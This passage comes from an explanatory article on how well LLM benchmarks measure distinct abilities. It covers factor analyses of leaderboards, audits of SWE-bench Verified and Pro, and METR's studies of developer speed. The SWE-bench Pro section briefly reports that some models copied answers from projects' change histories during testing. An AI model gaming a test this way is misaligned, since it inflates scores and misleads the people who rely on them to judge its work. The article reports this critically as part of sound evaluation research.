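| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | .818 |
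| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | .768 |

LiveCodeBench has the second-highest loading, so across these models contest programming follows the general factor more closely than competition mathematics does. This gives little reason to treat contest programming as a separate ability. But even with a single general factor, a model can do noticeably better on one benchmark than on another. Based on their loadings, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 should have a correlation of about .81. If scores are normally distributed, about a third of models will then have standardized scores on the two benchmarks that differ by at least 0.6 standard deviations.

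Parallel analysis treats the 156 models as independent, although many must be closely related. Even if they were equivalent to only 20 independent models, chance would produce a largest component explaining about 25% of the variance, far below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

Their result doesn't contradict Epoch's second component, because their ten benchmarks include none of the seven that dominate it. They had no tests of video or of using a computer's screen, so their data could not have shown that a family of models was unusually good or bad at these. The missing tests may also help explain why their general factor accounted for 75% of the variance and Epoch's first component for only about half.

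In the invented table, the result depends on which tests and models are included. If an analyst used only the two mathematics tests, the first component would account for 95% of the variance, and the analyst would report a single ability. If the analyst used only models A and B, which have the same total score across the four tests, the general component would disappear, and the main difference would be that one model is better at mathematics and the other at agentic work.

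Including people among the test-takers can also change how many abilities are needed to explain the scores. Haznitrama and colleagues used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. On a version with pictures, people in earlier research averaged 81%, while GPT-5 solved about 28%. On a version made of letters and symbols, nine people averaged 44% when they had to write the answer themselves, and GPT-5 scored 61%. A single scale of ability can't explain both results, because people did better than GPT-5 on one version and worse on the other.

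Sometimes the analyst chooses the number of factors, and software set to find four abilities will return four. If most of the table is empty, repeated runs may find different sets of four, and the analyst has to add assumptions to choose between them. A count of factors describes a particular collection of models and tests, so it can't establish how many abilities language models have.

### Deep and contingent explanations

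Epoch AI's post offers two explanations for the general component. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't help with the others. Developers pay to improve all these abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things.

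Separate abilities can produce much the same score table as a single general ability. Suppose there are ten abilities, none of which affects another, and one benchmark for each. Some developers spend more than others on all ten, and this accounts for three quarters of the variance on every benchmark. The rest is specific to each ability. Any two of the benchmarks will then correlate .75, and the first component will account for 78% of the variance, slightly more than the general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

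The two explanations lead to different predictions about new tasks and about training. If the deep explanation is right, a better model should also be better at a task that no developer has prepared for, and training on one subject should help with the rest. If the contingent explanation is right, scores on the unfamiliar task should stay flat until someone works on it, and each company's models should be strongest in the areas where the company has invested.

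AI has provided examples of both. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The experiments in which mathematics training partly improved contest programming fall between the two.

Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. However, that spending is compatible with the deep explanation if training on that data also improves other abilities.

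He suggests testing the explanations with an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on, to see whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

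Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models three kinds of psychological test adapted from tests for people. The models' average scores across all three correlated .86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only .09 with the benchmark average. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL solved about half of these picture puzzles, far more than GPT-5. Reading pictures may therefore be a separate ability that developers have to work on directly, though ten models are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

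### Claude models in 2026

If Claude's profile came from Anthropic's priorities, it could change when those priorities did. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) checked this using separate software engineering and mathematics indexes. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI calculates a subject index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks, which reduces floor and ceiling effects.

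Most generations of Claude models did better in software than their general indexes predicted, and the newest ones still did. They usually did worse than predicted in mathematics, but that gap seemed to be closing. The mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indexes, which is less than a month of progress by the best models.

Claude later took the lead on FrontierMath Tier 4, the mathematics benchmark with a negative weight in the 2025 analysis. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI tested both models with the same tools on version 2 of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, possibly on the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

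Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports similar strength on ArXivMath, which takes its problems from recent research papers. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 90.8%, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard error is about four points because the test has only 49 problems, so Opus 5 was clearly ahead of Gemini but perhaps not of GPT-5.6 Sol.

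Anthropic also gave Opus 5 the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which require full proofs. The model had no tools and wrote four solutions to each problem. Three AI models, two of them Claude models, judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The total was 42, and the gold-medal threshold was 29.

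This result rules out a serious weakness in olympiad mathematics, but it can't show whether Claude is still weaker in mathematics than in other subjects, because the score can't go any higher. A model from the Chinese company RedNote also got full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year earlier, the best AI systems had scored 35.

The agentic side of the pattern still appeared in July, though not on every test. Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 70.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the scores were 79.2% and 64.6%. But on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 72.7% to 68.8%.

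The contingent explanation fits these changes better than the deep one. A single ability would not explain why Claude's mathematics lagged behind its other skills and then caught up while its lead in software remained. A decision at Anthropic to work harder on mathematics would explain it, but Anthropic describes its training data too generally to confirm this. Some of the gap may also have been noise, since the component that revealed it was borderline.

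## The July 2026 leaderboard: two validity tests that disagree

On a leaderboard that covers several years, almost any two benchmarks agree, because newer models are usually larger, cost more to train and do better at nearly everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, reading scores correlate strongly with long-jump distances because older children are better at both. Most of that correlation disappears within a single year group.

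A statistician can remove such a trend by predicting each score from age (or, for AI models, from release date) and comparing what is left over. If two benchmarks correlate r with each other, and each correlates t with release date, the remaining correlation is

(r − t²) / (1 − t²)

If r is .79 and t is .70, the correlation that remains after controlling for time is .59. If r were .49, none would remain, because the trend over time would explain all of the correlation between the two benchmarks.

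*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release period instead. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. With only four models, unrelated benchmarks could easily produce 64%, so the drop is weak evidence. Two studies with more data adjusted the scores, one for model size and the other for release date.

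### Adjusting for size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed to new entries in March 2025. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, Kearns predicted the score from the model's number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

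This is the item response formula with size in place of ability. β is the task's difficulty, α is its discrimination and c is the score from pure guessing. Size explained 52% of the variation on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on the Web of Lies puzzles. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48, so most of the agreement had some other source.

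In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in scores on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size and that earlier studies had mistaken it for a general ability.

Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities" model to separate size from capability. It adds a step to ordinary factor analysis, in which an AI model's size helps determine each of its capabilities. Size can then affect scores only through the capabilities, and two AI models of the same size can still have different capabilities. Kearns also adjusted the scores for guessing and then converted them to log-odds.

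The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, when Kearns fitted the log-odds scores without any information about size. The change of scale, rather than the addition of size, had therefore broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the model on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity.

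Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict scores. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted their relationship to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and used the fit to predict the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Size alone did worse than the structured model on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks share something besides size. The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. It did better on 12 tasks, but if each method were equally likely to do better on any given task, a result at least that good would occur 18% of the time. One task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference between their averages.

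### Five predictions about a leaderboard

Some leaderboards now include benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) calls these economic benchmarks and examines whether they add anything to a general score. Zhu used the July 6, 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same way. Haznitrama and colleagues had earlier found a single dominant factor in scores from the same company.

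Zhu's data covered 421 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results rest on those. Four of the benchmarks were economic:

- GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal
- τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which a model uses tools to serve simulated customers

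Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data. The plan predates the snapshot by 59 minutes, according to file records, but Zhu deposited it publicly only later and acknowledges that a registry's timestamp would be stronger evidence.

| Prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%: met |
| It follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%: met |
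| Adjusting for date shrinks it | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points: not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor: not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks gain | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), and all four gain: met with linear methods |

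The first factor's share fell 14.9 points after the date adjustment, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but the miss means little because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which includes both no fall and a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

The threshold also rested on a misreading, which Zhu corrects in an appendix. Zhu had thought Kearns's results showed that adjusting for size cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%.

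The first factor's share depends heavily on the method. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but a single factor's share is always 100%, so Zhu calculated the shares from a three-factor solution. Using ranks instead of scores raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 94.5%, and using log-odds raised it to 91.8%. Both changes are larger than the effect of the date adjustment.

In the three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks did load mainly on the same factor after the date adjustment, but so did others.

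| Benchmark | Economic? | Loading on the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Yes | 1.01 |
| GDPval | Yes | .84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | No | .82 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, with a penalty for false answers) | No | .69 |
| τ³-Banking | Yes | .54 |
| τ²-Bench | Yes | .50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | .32 |
| GPQA Diamond | No | .01 |

A loading can exceed 1 when factors are correlated, as they are here. A knowledge test loads more heavily on this factor than two of the economic benchmarks do, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for it even if there were stronger evidence that the factor is separate.

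### What the adjustment takes away

Adjusting for release date removes real progress along with any distortion. Twelve-year-olds read better than six-year-olds, and a study that removed the effect of age would discard that difference. Similarly, newer AI models have better data, algorithms and training, and some of the resulting ability rises steadily with release date. In the extreme case, if a single general ability grew by the same amount every month and every new model was exactly on the trend, the adjustment would remove that ability completely and leave only noise. An analyst might then conclude that the benchmarks had nothing in common.

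Zhu recognises this and uses the adjustment to ask what the benchmarks measure beyond what a model's release date would predict. That question is useful for someone choosing between models released in the same month, but less useful for someone asking how much AI has improved since last year, because the adjustment removes that improvement.

The same objection applies to Kearns's description of the general factor as illusory. If larger models reason better because they are larger, a factor that correlates with size may be measuring reasoning. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor.

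The adjustment can also remove too little. Two models released in the same week may differ greatly in size and cost, and the larger one will tend to score higher on every benchmark, so a general factor that remains after adjusting for date could still come from differences in spending. Zhu had training computation figures for only 58 configurations. Adjusting those for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3, possibly because later models also tend to use more computation. Zhu also fitted a straight line to the date trend, but an S-shaped curve fit the first factor slightly better, so some of the trend may remain in the adjusted scores.

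### Hiding one benchmark and predicting it

Zhu's other test does not depend on the date adjustment. Zhu hides the scores on one economic benchmark and summarises each model's results on the other eleven, either as a plain average or as three factor scores. A regression fitted to four fifths of the models then uses this summary to predict the hidden scores of the rest. This is repeated until every model's score has been predicted. Each time, Zhu re-estimates the factors without the models being predicted, because their scores would otherwise influence the factors used to predict them.

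The average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain of 3.7 percentage points is small relative to the total variance, but it removes about a sixth of the error left by the average. Release date and model size together explained only 45.9%.

Some of the configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings, which could have made prediction too easy. But the gain was 0.038 when Zhu repeated the test on 89 distinct models. The gain was also positive with two, four and five factors. Of the four benchmarks, only τ²-Bench had an interval that included zero.

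These results come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs while keeping the weights small. The result reversed with methods based on decision trees. Replacing the average with three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, and predictions got worse for all four economic benchmarks.

The reversal probably comes more from the methods than from the benchmarks. A linear method can recover a model's general level by adding its three factor scores. A decision tree splits on one input at a time (for example, whether the first factor is above 0.4), so it needs many splits to approximate a sum, and 96 configurations are too few to learn those splits well. The trees also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given the average. A sceptic can still fairly object that Zhu's plan did not say which method would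 decide the question, and that Zhu chose ridge regression because it had the lowest error.

The baseline may also have been too easy to beat. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, while a regression on three factor scores can give more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Part of the gain could therefore come from better weighting, even if the benchmarks measure a single ability. The score from a one-factor model would be a tougher baseline. Zhu did try the first of the three factors alone, but it explained only 11% of the variance, far less than the average did, so it was not a good measure of general ability.

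### How both verdicts can be right

The two tests require very different amounts of evidence. Parallel analysis measures factors in units of one benchmark's variance, so with twelve benchmarks the total is always 12. Before the date adjustment, the first factor accounted for 9.53, which left 2.47 for all the others. The second accounted for 0.91. To pass, it had to exceed the threshold from random data, 1.57, which is almost two thirds of that remainder. Random data have no dominant factor, so much more variance is left for their second factor. A strong general factor therefore makes it very hard for this test to detect any others. Another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, favoured four factors.

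The predictive test measures only whether the extra information reduces the error. A second factor of 0.91 accounts for about 8% of the total variance, which is too little for parallel analysis to retain it but more than enough to explain a gain of 3.7 points.

The tests also measure slightly different things. Using several factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average, more than for the economic ones. This suggests that the leaderboard has more than one dimension, but that none is unique to the economic benchmarks. Zhu would have had to hide all four economic benchmarks at once to find out whether they measure something the other eight don't. Instead, three were always available to help predict the fourth.

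A larger table gives better evidence for a second dimension. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, with 23% of the cells filled. They hid some known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors, and two factors worked best. Their final method had a median error of 4.6 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only older data and five scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, so the pattern carries over to later models.

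The five benchmarks that best predicted scores on the rest were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. In 2023, contest programming results had seemed inconsistent with those of other benchmarks, but they had since become among the most useful for predicting a model's other scores. Contest programming may track general ability unusually closely, or supply information that the other four benchmarks lack. The published scores come from many sources with different prompts and settings, which probably adds to the errors.

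### A procedure for new benchmarks

Zhu turns the two tests into a procedure for designers who want to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct. They first adjust the scores on every benchmark for release date, run a factor analysis on what remains, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. They then hide the new benchmark's scores and check whether several factors predict them better than an average does. They use a linear method for this second test and also report tree-based results.

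According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both tests measures a new construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks, and one that passes neither measures general progress again.

The last of these conclusions can be badly wrong. In Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only .09 with the average of standard benchmarks. If no other benchmark on a leaderboard tested the same skill, neither an average nor several factors would predict its scores, and a single test cannot form a shared factor. The matrices benchmark could therefore fail both of Zhu's tests even though it plainly isn't another measure of general progress. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs evidence from outside the leaderboard.

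*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) interprets prediction errors differently. It hides half of each system's scores on 54 agentic benchmarks and treats a benchmark as redundant if the others predict its scores well and as unique if they don't. This test would classify the picture puzzles as unusual. But noise also makes scores hard to predict, so a short or badly scored benchmark could look unique too. Testing the same models twice would help separate the two cases, since a noisy benchmark's first set of scores would be a poor predictor of its second.

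### The same ranking with a different rate of progress

Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still disagree about how much the newest model has improved. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper estimates how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. It places 782 models on one capability scale, using ten older benchmarks to link earlier models with later ones. Six of the ten showed differential item functioning, meaning that equally capable models from different years performed differently on them. This could be because later models had trained on the questions, or because of other differences between the years, such as new training methods.

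Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of .998 between the old and new rankings. The estimated annual fall in price changed much more. The table gives this estimate under three ways of handling uncertainty about each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |
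| Pull uncertain estimates towards typical ones | 53% | 30% |
| Ignore the uncertainty | 59% | 32% |

The treatment in the first row was the one planned in advance, and the interval for its change includes zero. The changes in the other two rows are too large to be chance.

The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks, but the relation between capability and price changed. When the analysis ignored uncertainty, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the price difference associated with an extra unit of capability. The same gain in capability was therefore worth less, so the estimated fall in price was smaller.

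### Whether a factor needs a theory

Kearns describes one factor as simple counting and parsing, another as semantic intuition, and a third as tracking changes over several steps. These descriptions are plausible, but they are based on which tasks loaded on each factor, and someone else could choose different names from the same list.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that benchmark design should start with a theory. It suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A designer who wanted to measure reasoning would list the tasks that make it up, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and write down how it should relate to other abilities, for example that it should correlate with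 working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The designer would then build a benchmark for each task, check it against other benchmarks of the same task, and test whether the correlations across many models match the theory.

If they don't match, the problem could be the benchmark, the theory or the choice of models. The paper recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because AI researchers have less experience of validating tests than psychologists do. But on a leaderboard where the average correlation is .79, reasoning will probably correlate with emotional intelligence however good the benchmarks are, because the newer models are better at both. A designer would need to adjust for date or size, or compare models of similar age and cost, before blaming the benchmark or the theory.

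The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects more radically that correlations are never enough to establish validity. In his view, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The paper replies that such causes would produce correlations. A benchmark that fits the expected pattern has therefore passed a necessary test, even if the fit doesn't prove that the ability exists.

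The predictive test partly avoids the dispute. It checks whether three factors predict GDPval scores better than an average does, and the result doesn't depend on what the factors are called. A buyer deciding whether to look at more than one column of a leaderboard can use that result without a theory of intelligence.

But prediction can't show what a benchmark measures. If developers had trained on the questions of all twelve benchmarks, the scores might predict one another very well and still be poor evidence of ability. Grouping the benchmarks also requires a theory of what each one measures. Zhu's plan counted Terminal-Bench Hard as economic, but the analysis classed it as scientific coding. Anyone running the stricter test, which hides all the economic benchmarks at once, would first have to decide whether Terminal-Bench Hard is one of them.

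## Contest results and everyday software work

A benchmark can predict scores on a dozen others and still poorly predict how useful a model is at work. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at AtCoder in July 2026, but few people solve contest problems for a living. Such a win has criterion validity to the extent that it predicts useful programming.

Researchers can answer it by comparing models' scores with an outcome at work. The outcome is a measurement too, and its errors weaken the correlation:

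r = ρ · √(R₁ · R₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, ρ (rho) is the correlation without measurement error, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the score and the outcome. Reliability is roughly the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. If ρ is .80, R₁ is .90 and R₂ is .50, the observed correlation is only .54, so inconsistent judges can make a good test seem to predict the outcome poorly.

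Benchmark scores can correlate perfectly with the share of each model's changes that a team accepts and still overstate that share. If each model's acceptance rate were exactly half its score, the correlation would be 1, but anyone who relied on the scores would expect twice as much usable work as the models delivered.

### What contests leave out

A contestant gets a complete problem statement, starts from an empty file, and never has to revisit the program once the judge accepts it. A working programmer usually changes code that other people wrote, often to meet a vague or partly mistaken request. The change must not break anything else, colleagues have to approve it, and someone may need to alter it years later.

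Contest organisers want to find out who is best at devising and coding algorithms, and complete problem statements and automatic judging make that comparison fair. Contests cover a small part of software engineering, so construct under-representation arises only when someone treats their results as a measure of the whole field.

A narrow test may still predict a broad outcome, as Cronbach and Meehl's block test might predict something an employer cares about. Contest results could predict good maintenance work if both depended on careful reasoning, but finding out whether they predict it requires data from real projects.

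### SWE-bench Verified

Repository benchmarks come closer to everyday work by taking their tasks from existing software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have already dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that it fixes the problem and that everything else still works.

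Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 with the post *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. In early 2025 the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the 500. In the six months to February 2026 the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

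In 49 of these, the tests depended on details that the issue did not mention. One set of tests requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for extra features. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated in a review that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If no model could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best reported score.

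But models did solve some tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is about the difference between a score of 74.9% and one of 80.9%. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

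OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the official solutions and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such hints. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, so outsiders can't work out how much prior exposure to the tasks raised scores.

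OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from public and private repositories. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it reached this figure. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and together judged 249 to be broken.

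The top score is too high for all of these tasks to have been impossible. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones. The engineers considered lax tests, which accepted incomplete work, the main fault in about 69 tasks. That still leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. (With the lower count of 200, the figure is 26.) The models may have guessed what the tests required or known the original solution.

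A model can also find the solution during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes. Removing those records from the test environment would prevent this, and is easier than removing a solution from a finished model's training data.

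These faults make even large differences between models hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on SWE-bench Pro but trailed it on DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch. Leaks, faulty tests, or differences in the kinds of work the two benchmarks include could have contributed to the reversal.

Scores on Verified and Pro can also show how much harder Pro is only if they come from the same model in the same harness. Epoch AI upgraded its harness for Verified in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, so even its own older and newer scores are not directly comparable. As a precaution, the Center for AI Safety checked that its harness could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

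### Patches that maintainers would merge

To get into a project, a patch must pass the tests, and the project's maintainers must also agree to merge it into the shared code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, published a direct comparison of these two standards (METR, 2026).

Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, all run in Epoch AI's harness. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

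METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% to correct for inconsistent reviewing, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted counted as reaching 50% of the human standard. On average, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests after this correction, and 35 points lower without it. These figures imply that a little under 60% of the patches passed the tests and a little over 20% were acceptable to maintainers, or about a third after the correction.

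The correction is approximate. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which METR left out of its margins of error. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of test-passing patches that deserved merging would be about 50% rather than 57%.

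The two measures also disagreed about progress from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Most of the improvement was in patches that now worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, only three more than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code was much worse than Sonnet 4.5's.

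Over the whole period, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But the review was lenient in that maintainers ignored the usual requirement to write new tests. The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines.

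The study also checked whether the tests rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. OpenAI's audit probably found more unfair tests because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3 often failed, where such tests should be most common. That selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accepted poor work, which METR's maintainers found often.

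### Whether developers work faster

Merged patches are still an intermediate outcome. An employer may care more about how long the work takes, and METR has studied this in two randomised experiments. In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

In the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval +2% to +39%). The best models at the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Anyone who read that score as the share of a developer's work that AI could take over would have made a badly wrong prediction.

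The second study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first study (−38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%), though both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withheld three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be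 only 14%.

Developers' time became harder to measure because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speedup on those tasks fits METR's concern about missing tasks.

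Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that a newer model can save researchers much more time than an older one on one task, but it had no group working without AI.

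People's own estimates are much higher than the results of the randomised studies. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speedup of three times, and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew how much developers had overestimated their speed in the past, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

A company may not produce more even when its individual programmers do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Adopting agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of patches submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically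 significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more patches needed revision. The firms were not randomly assigned to adopt agents, so the estimates depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. But the result fits the finding in METR's maintainer study that code can pass its tests and still leave a lot of work for reviewers.

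### Very large jobs in 2026

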